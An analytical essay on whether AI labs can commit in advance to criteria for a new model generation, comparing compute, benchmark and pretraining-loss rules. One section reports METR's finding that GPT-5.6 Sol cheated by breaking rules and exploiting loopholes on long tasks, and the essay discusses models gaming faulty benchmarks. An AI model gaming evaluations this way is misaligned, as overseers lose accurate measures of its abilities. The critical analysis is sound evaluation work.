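# Whether AI labs can commit in advance to the criteria for releasing a new model generation

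## What a model generation is and what it means to commit in advance

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. A model generation is a group of models that a lab presents as one step beyond its predecessors, usually with a new whole number or a new name. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Before each launch, the lab has to decide whether the model is good enough to carry the new number and safe enough for people outside the company to use. Labs generally decide case by case, once the test results are in. They could instead fix their criteria beforehand and let others hold them to those criteria. A criterion is a stated condition that a model or its safeguards must meet before a decision.

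Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported for the Wall Street Journal on Orion, OpenAI's project to build GPT-5. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* summarized the Journal's findings that the project was over budget, months late and not certain to work. Fudzilla (2024) wrote that OpenAI's researchers reportedly relied on subjective "vibes" to judge whether Orion was ready to be GPT-5, and that the results so far were not encouraging. That account is second-hand, and it doesn't rule out that OpenAI also had a written test. But OpenAI did change its plan for the name in February 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 would instead be a system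 combining the GPT series with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

### From a training run to a name

Training begins with pretraining, the largest phase, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Most of what the model knows comes from this phase. For years labs made progress mainly by scaling it up, which Fortune (2025), covering the launch of GPT-4.5, described as building ever bigger models on ever more data.

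Post-training is the later training that shapes what a pretrained model does with its knowledge. For example, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that OpenAI made the model less sycophantic by training it on examples that would normally lead it to agree too readily and teaching it not to. The rate of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. A lab can post-train the same pretrained model many times, so one pretraining run can yield a series of products.

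Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, either before its release or without any release. It can be substantial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the two models with helping the company's engineers, during prerelease testing, to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on safety tests that the lab published with the model, has a separate section on internal deployment.

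Release means making the model available to people outside the lab, even if only to a few at first. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI first opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organizations in its Daybreak cybersecurity program and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and developers access within days.

A lab makes three decisions about a model: whether to train it, whether to release it, and what to name it. The lab decides to start training before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. By the time of release, it has a finished model to test. It can choose the name last, and no technical fact dictates the choice. OpenAI trained Orion as the GPT-5 project, released it as GPT-4.5 at 15 to 30 times the price of the older GPT-4o, and gave the name GPT-5 to a different system almost six months later. A lab could also train a model, use it internally, and never release or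 name it. A promise about one of these decisions therefore leaves the other two open. For example, a promise not to start a training run of a given size without specified security measures restricts training but doesn't determine what the resulting model is called.

Expectations, among other things, come to depend on a model's name, though naming may look like the least serious of the three. Fudzilla held that OpenAI's valuation of $157 billion rested largely on the promise of GPT-5. When the model arrived, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that customers were angry about how it worked. John Licato, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of South Florida, described major releases more modestly in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), saying that researchers build on each other's small changes and "when you've had enough of those minor changes,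 you call it a major release". If he is right, somebody has to decide how much change makes a release major, and the version number doesn't determine that.

A contract can also depend on a label. On the day GPT-5 came out, Fortune (2025) listed "AGI control clauses" among the sources of tension between OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He could leave the question open in a press briefing, but two companies with money at stake would need a test that both had accepted beforehand.

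OpenAI retires models by name, but it doesn't always publish a separate safety report for each name. Its *Model Release Notes* record that on May 28, 2026 it gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, however, it referred readers to the system card for o3, explaining that both products used the same underlying model. A rule requiring a new review for every new name would have required a separate one for o3-pro.

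### What counts as a commitment

Most statements that labs make about their future models are not commitments. Some are forecasts, such as Altman's statement in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were "weeks/months" away. GPT-4.5 came out about two weeks later and GPT-5 in August. If GPT-5 had taken two years, Altman's forecast would have been wrong, but he wouldn't have broken a promise.

Other statements are intentions. Altman called uniting OpenAI's models a "top goal", and at the launch of GPT-5 the company planned to merge its parts into a single model "in the near future". In May 2026 OpenAI was still listing GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking as separate models. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI to drop confusing model naming with release of GPT-5* reported a similar hope for simpler names, but OpenAI has since added more of them. People may sincerely intend to do something and still change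 their minds without breaking an obligation to anyone.

A published policy is firmer, since the company has told staff and the public how it intends to act while the policy stands, but the company can still change it. OpenAI calls its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, a "living document", and revised it in September, October and December 2025. Those revisions may well have been improvements, but OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to make them.

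A binding commitment is a promise that a lab makes before the outcome is known and cannot drop without a penalty or another party's consent. Real promises vary in how closely they meet this definition, and they can be graded on four properties.

- **Stated before the result is known.** A lab that picks its test after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that the model passed. GPT-5 is a case in point. With reasoning set to high or medium it led a widely used index of ten benchmarks, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 it scored 9.9% against 16% for xAI's Grok 4. Anyone choosing between those two tests in August 2025 was choosing the verdict.
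- **Specific enough to fail.** There must be some possible result that everyone would recognize as a breach. In March 2024 Altman spoke of releasing "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that", perhaps a little better or worse than people would expect. No model could have failed to fit that description by much.
- **Costly to drop.** The cost may be money, a legal sanction, or the need to win over somebody who can refuse. Embarrassment counts for something too, but the lab itself decides whether the embarrassment is worth bearing.
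- **Checkable by others.** A threshold in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) can be perfectly exact and still leave outsiders dependent on the lab's own figure.

Applied to OpenAI's statements above, the four properties give the following grades.

| Statement | Stated before the result | Specific enough to fail | Costly to drop | Checkable by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
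| GPT-5 is "weeks/months" away | Yes | Barely: "months" has no upper limit | No stated penalty | Yes, by the release date |
| GPT-5's parts will merge "in the near future" | Yes | No: it has no date | No stated penalty | In part: outsiders see products, and not always the models behind them |
| The Model Spec | Yes, for later behaviour | In places | No: OpenAI can revise it | In part: anyone can compare the text with what the models do |
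| o3 leaves ChatGPT after 90 days | Yes | Yes: August 26, 2026 | No stated penalty | Yes, by any paying user |

The retirement notice comes closest, but it lacks the third property and concerns an old product that few people were still using. A hypothetical promise with all four properties might say that the lab will not release its next model until a named outside tester has confirmed a stated result on a stated test, and that it will pay its customers a fixed sum if it releases the model sooner. It is unclear whether a lab could sensibly make such a promise, and it would first have to define "its next model".

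### Three hard cases for the idea of a generation

Current model names only partly show what counts as a generation. OpenAI combines a number with a word for the tier. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the model for the hardest projects and Sol is the efficient one for everyday work, at a quarter of Astra's price. Anthropic puts the tier first, as in Claude Fable 5.2, and its tiers need not share a number. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it described Claude Opus 4.8 as its next most capable model. Google also pairs a number with a second word, as in Gemini 4 Carbon. The numbers count steps within one company and can't be used to compare models across companies. The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's own test results on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini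 4 Carbon 41.1%. Even within OpenAI the numbers have changed meaning, since by an older rule of thumb each whole number stood for about a hundred times more training compute.

GPT-5 was a system of several models. OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for hard ones, and a router that decided which of the two should handle each request. Smaller versions took over when users reached their limits, and Pro subscribers also got GPT-5 pro, which outside experts preferred to GPT-5 thinking in 67.8% of comparisons. If OpenAI had promised in 2024 to use the name only for a model that made at most half as many factual errors as its predecessor, whether GPT-5 met the promise would depend on which part was tested and which earlier model counted as the predecessor. OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5 gave about 45% fewer responses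 with a factual error than GPT-4o, which would fall short of the promise, and that GPT-5 thinking gave about 80% fewer than o3, which would meet it.

Safety results also differed between the models. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires stronger protection under its safety framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards. It announced no such decision for the fast model. The system also kept changing after launch, because OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching between models. A criterion for a system like this has to specify the component, the settings and the date of the test, or the lab can choose them afterwards.

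Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raise the opposite difficulty, because they are one model under two names. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic describing them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Any criterion that measures the underlying model, such as its training compute, must give the same result for both. A criterion about safety in use can properly give different results, because an unvetted customer can get less out of Fable than a vetted laboratory can get out of Mythos.

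The safeguards can even change which model replies. For Fable 5, the June version, Anthropic routed queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, which happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Release criteria therefore have to cover the safeguards and the intended users as well as the model, while the criteria for a generation can cover the model alone. If a promise about release mentioned only the name Mythos, the lab could technically keep it while selling the same model to everyone as Fable, with whatever safeguards it liked.

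Point releases, which change only the number after the decimal point, seem at first easy to classify as updates within a generation. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". OpenAI moved Sol to GPT-6.1 a few weeks later and released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* treats all of these as updates within one GPT-6 generation. The gain in ability also looks modest enough for a point release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) relays OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

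Yet GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had offered the public at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity adds that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result. The whole-number release in September had not involved that threshold. A lab that had promised a full safety review for each new generation could therefore have skipped the review for GPT-6.2 without breaking its promise. Laws that attach duties to a "new model" must also define what makes a model new.

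Treating every decimal release as a new generation would also miss some changes. Levytam reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) that "GPT-6.2" in ChatGPT's main chat window is a separately tuned version of Sol. OpenAI also often changes a model without changing its name, as it did with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Most such updates adjust tone or length. But in April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too easily, and on April 29 it announced that it had rolled the update back. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a promise to test each newly named model would not have covered the change.

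## Training compute and benchmark scores as criteria for a new generation

For several years OpenAI's version numbers roughly tracked the training compute of each model. In OpenAI's video *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (2025), a member of the team behind that model described a convention of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, transcribed the remark in his notes on the video and took it as the reason OpenAI had not called the model GPT-5. OpenAI never promised to keep to the convention, but it is precise enough to work out what would have happened if it had been binding.

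### The hundredfold convention

As a formula, the convention looks like this:

version = 4 + log₁₀(C / C₄) / 2

C is the new model's training compute and C₄ is GPT-4's. The logarithm is 1 for a tenfold increase in compute and 2 for a hundredfold increase. The formula divides it by two because a whole version number requires a hundredfold increase. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute is therefore half a version ahead, or GPT-4.5.

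| Training compute relative to GPT-4 | Version by the formula |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 3 |
| The same | 4 |
| 3 times | 4.24 |
| 10 times | 4.5 |
| 100 times | 5 |
| 10,000 times | 6 |

Errors in the compute estimates change the formula's result fairly little. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute) and assumes a hundredfold step per generation, which implies about 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 3 × 10²⁷ for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10²⁷ for a GPT-5 that had continued the trend. The two GPT-5 figures differ by a factor of three, which is about a quarter of a version number in the formula.

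OpenAI's explanation of the name GPT-4.5 fits the formula. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen on launch day why the model wasn't GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI could predict what another tenfold increase in compute would achieve, and that this model "aligns with what 4.5 would be". In the video, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, also spoke of aiming for another tenfold jump.

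Another possible explanation for the name is the model's performance. OpenAI had trained the model as its GPT-5 project, but two former employees cited in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) said it never showed the across-the-board improvement that the name GPT-5 called for. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different rules. If compute determined the name, a tenfold increase could never have produced GPT-5, however good the model was. If the former employees are right, OpenAI would have given the number 5 to a model that performed well enough (unless it had originally planned a much larger run), and it used the compute convention only to explain the name afterwards.

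GPT-5 then broke the convention. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, which had not happened before in the series. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates such figures from public evidence and says the exact numbers are uncertain. If the comparison is right, the formula gives GPT-5 a number below 4.5. Epoch AI adds that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, so the formula would number them below 4.24.

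So a binding version of the convention would have forced OpenAI, in August 2025, to give the better model a lower number. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve models through post-training, and that doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and data than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic was beating it at coding.

GPT-6 Astra is even further from the formula. OpenAI has published no compute figure for it, but InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it was the first model trained on more than 100,000 GPU chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. By the formula, GPT-6 needs 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If each chip can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40% of this, 100,000 chips would need about 48 years, and a million would need almost five.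 OpenAI therefore can't have meant the 6 as two more hundredfold steps. The size of the cluster is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* quotes Brockman as saying at the launch briefing that something in the model was "qualitatively improved", which is a judgement about its abilities rather than its compute.

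Commercial pressure alone might have ended the convention that each new generation uses a hundred times the training compute of the last. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. Following the convention from GPT-4's launch in March 2023, OpenAI would have had to wait until around January 2026 to release GPT-5 and around the end of 2028 to release GPT-6.

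### Why compute is a misleading measure

The formula depends on C, which is hard to define, partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a given amount of compute produces a better model each year. To allow for this, tmychow uses "effective compute", the physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, and assumes that efficiency improves fourfold a year. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, so its tenfold increase in physical compute becomes a 160-fold increase in effective compute, for which the formula gives 5.1. OpenAI could have defended either this number or the one based on physical compute. Chen mentioned both compute and efficiency improvements in his answer to Kantrowitz, but didn't say whether the order of magnitude included the efficiency improvements.

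Effective compute is the more sensible quantity, but it can't be measured directly. Estimating it means working out how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance, which requires a measure of performance. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The employee thought efficiency gains were such a large part of recent acceleration that log-perplexity, a model's average error on unseen text, would be a much better guide than compute alone.

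Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error during post-training, distorts the count more severely. According to Epoch AI, labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 of post-training, tripling the pretraining raises the total from 101 to 301 and adds 0.24 to the version number. Tripling the post-training instead raises the total to 103 and adds 0.004, though the model improves at least as much.

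Epoch AI also gives an example in dollars, which supposes that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same overall performance would have required only $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The total falls about ninefold, so the formula lowers the version number by almost 0.5 for a model that is just as good. Epoch AI calls the saving a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. Even if it is too high by half, the formula would still give a model a lower version number for being trained efficiently.

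When a model is trained on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, the lab must decide whether to count the other model's training compute too. Suppose a lab trains a large model with ten times GPT-4's compute, then has it write examples to train a small model that uses as much compute as GPT-4 did. By its own compute, the small model counts as GPT-4. If the lab adds the large model's training compute, the total is eleven times GPT-4's and the small model counts as GPT-4.52. Epoch AI raises this problem but doesn't settle it. InfoCity reports that earlier models played a substantial role in the training of GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not remote.

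Before a large training run, a lab makes many smaller ones to find out what works. Epoch AI counts only the final run when it ranks GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 in training compute. It thinks the whole development of GPT-5 probably took more compute, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A lab that had promised to count "the compute used to develop the model" could therefore have justified the name GPT-5, at least as a step up from GPT-4.5, but not if it had promised to count "the compute of the training run".

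Outsiders would have trouble checking any of these figures. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. It estimated, partly from satellite images, that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. The highest total chip time these ranges allow is 4.6 times the lowest, a difference of a third of a version number. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's early reasoning models used 1% to 30% of the compute of the underlying model. Where developers disclose still less, Epoch AI has begun its check on compute by using benchmark scores to look for large models.

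A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective over time, which matters for laws that use one. Epoch AI found that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of them wouldn't be the best available even when they were released.

Compute has an advantage over test scores because a lab knows its compute budget before it starts training, when there is no model to test. That makes compute a reasonable trigger for precautions around a training run. It is a poor basis for naming a model generation, since the name is supposed to give customers some information about the resulting model, and compute measures only the resources used to train it.

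### How four benchmark rules would have fared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. It measures what a model can do regardless of how the lab trained it, so the objections about efficiency and synthetic data do not apply. However, it is hard to choose the benchmark and the passing score a year ahead.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI rounds this to 98% in its announcement and describes the benchmark as saturated. If OpenAI had decided in September 2025 to reserve the number 6 for a model that scored 50%, the threshold would have looked demanding, at ten times the best score to date. Astra would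 have passed it easily, so the rule would have agreed with OpenAI's decision to call the model GPT-6.

A stricter rule would have been vulnerable to errors in the problem set. The 5% came from the original 50 problems and the 97.6% from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error made the official answer wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on that set. A promise of 90% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" would then have been impossible to meet on the edition that existed when the lab made it, but easy for Astra to meet on the corrected one. The 50% threshold would have been achievable on both editions, which is an argument for leaving a wide margin.

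SWE-bench Verified would have been a worse criterion. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and automatic tests check whether a model's fix for each one works. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers an audit OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

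Suppose a lab had promised in February 2025 to reserve its next whole version number for a model that scored 90%. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved every problem correctly, but whose solutions to those 82 failed the tests, would have scored a little under 84% and missed the bar. To reach 90%, it would have needed luck or some memory of the expected solutions. By the time the lab applied the rule, a pass would therefore have been more suspicious than a narrow failure. The lab would have known this from OpenAI's audit, but would still have had to tell its customers whether the model had passed.

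ARC-AGI-3 would have been hard to use as a release criterion for reasons unrelated to its questions. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a model into small games without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules and win. ARC Prize released it only in March 2026, when the best leading model scored 0.5%, so a rule written a year before GPT-6 Astra would have had to name an older test. Even if OpenAI had written a rule at the benchmark's launch requiring 90%, the rule would not have settled whether Astra qualified, because six months later ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

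The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and keep. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

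There is a decent case for each harness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard test exists so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. OpenAI complained that this test understates what its models can do in practice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at small games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning. The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing companies, though something closer to the product makes more sense for a promise about what customers will get. But OpenAI published this argument in July 2026,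 four months after the benchmark came out, and a rule written in March would probably not have mentioned the harness.

In the last case, a model's score depended on how its testers counted cheating. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The usual practice, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, is to count a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Counted that way, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the horizon rose above 270 hours. R&D World reports that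 discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed METR's data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

In late 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If OpenAI had then reserved the next whole version number for a model with five times that horizon, the threshold would have been 13.5 hours. Sol would miss that threshold on the estimate of 11.3 hours but meet it on the estimate of 270. The 71-hour estimate is also above the threshold, but the lower end of its interval is half an hour below it. A rule written a full year ahead, in June 2025, would also have referred to a set of tasks that METR replaced in January 2026. The 11.3-hour estimate, which follows METR's usual practice, is itself uncertain. It could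 be too high because any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success, or too low because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

### Goodhart's law

Some of these failures would have happened even if no lab had cared about its score, because problem sets contain mistakes and testers improve their methods. But committing to a score in advance adds another problem, known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target.

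SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen without anyone setting out to cheat. At first, a higher score mostly meant that a model was better at fixing software, because there was no other easy way to raise it. Once labs began competing on the benchmark, they had reason to train on similar problems and to prefer whichever version of a model scored higher. They had much less reason to search their training data for leaked solutions, since finding them could only lower the score. As models solved most of the sound problems, faulty ones made up a growing share of the rest. A lab could then raise its score by improving the model's coding, but also by training a model that guessed what a faulty test expected or remembered the published fix. As a result, scores kept rising but became a weaker measure of coding ability.

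Ordinary advertising was enough to make SWE-bench Verified lose its value as a measure, even though no lab had bound itself to it. A binding criterion would make the score matter more, since a few points could decide whether a flagship product launched under the promised name. Keeping the questions secret helps by preventing memorization. One speaker in the GPT-4.5 video remarked that tests become "somewhat Degenerate" when a model can train on the entire internet, and ARC Prize scores models on a set that it does not publish. Even with secret questions, a lab that can submit one candidate after another will still learn which changes raise the score.

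Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* observes that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by around GPT-4. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. A lab could use a benchmark to define its next generation, but could hardly use it again for the one after, so a lasting commitment would need a procedure for choosing new tests as well as a passing score.

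### What a benchmark criterion must fix beforehand

A usable rule for, say, the name GPT-7 would have to settle five matters before anyone had seen a result.

- The version of the test, and what happens if its owner corrects or withdraws it. After a correction, the lab could rerun the predecessor on the new edition and require the same margin over it. After a withdrawal it would need a substitute named in advance.
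- The harness, which must be the same for the new model and the old one. Many reports of Astra's launch set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that its own did too. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold gain, and a fair comparison.
- The effort budget, with its unit. ARC Prize's Standard run of Astra cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000. A cap of $20,000 would have disqualified the lower score and kept the higher one, so a rule that named a budget and forgot the harness would have chosen the harness by accident. A cap in dollars also loosens whenever prices fall, and a cap in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) does not.
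- The scoring of cheating. The rule has to define it, say who looks for it and with what access, and fix how a detected case counts. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, and a tester who saw only the answers would presumably have caught less. Counting cheating as failure is the safest default, since it gives the lab no reward for a model that exploits loopholes, but the rule should also set a rate of cheating above which the whole result is void.
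- Who runs the test, and who may publish the result. METR is independent of OpenAI, yet its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both disclose that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. For a binding criterion, the tester would need the right to publish a failing score without permission. It would also need the right to report that it could not obtain a valid measurement, as METR did for Sol, and the rule would have to treat that report as a criterion not met.

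## Pretraining loss as a criterion

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that labs should agree on limits tied to it. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's average error on unseen text. It avoids some of the faults of both training compute and benchmarks. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the lab uses no more compute, and there is no fixed list of problems that models could finish solving within a year.

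### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text as a series of tokens. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, testers look up the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, and average over the whole text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on.

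If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity L, is 1.15. The last token accounts for half of the total because its probability was so low. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, here about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

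With natural logarithms, as in this formula, the unit is the nat. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, uses logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits. Machine-learning researchers usually quote loss in nats. If OpenAI does too, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 saves 0.15 nats per token, or 15 nats over 100 tokens, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million. The better model would therefore give a typical 100-token passage a probability 3.3 million times as high. For a single token the change is modest, from a typical probability of 40% to one of 47%. (If the unit were bits, the factor over 100 tokens would be about 33,000.)

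### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tested these models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the unit is nats | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
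|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, which he doesn't name | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Models he expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki adds that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses were below 0.8. The series starts with GPT-3.5 because, he says, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on data that makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability. That matters to anyone who wants to base a rule on the series. He reported results on code because OpenAI relies on them most to track its own progress.

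### The curve and the names

OpenAI's version numbers do not follow the curve. Zvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on it, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores. He thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 is far below GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model is lower still.

Cotra and Denain (2026) published a two-part linear fit to the plot for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit supports Zvi's reading. It implies a fall of 0.07 to 0.09 over the whole slow period, depending on the starting point in 2022. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which leaves almost nothing for the three years after GPT-4. The fit implies a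 fall of about 0.12 between February 2026 and the release of GPT-6.2 in November, though less than a year of models is a short basis for a trend.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the data as rare support from a closed lab for the claim in his title. The claim fits 2026 better than the previous three years. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

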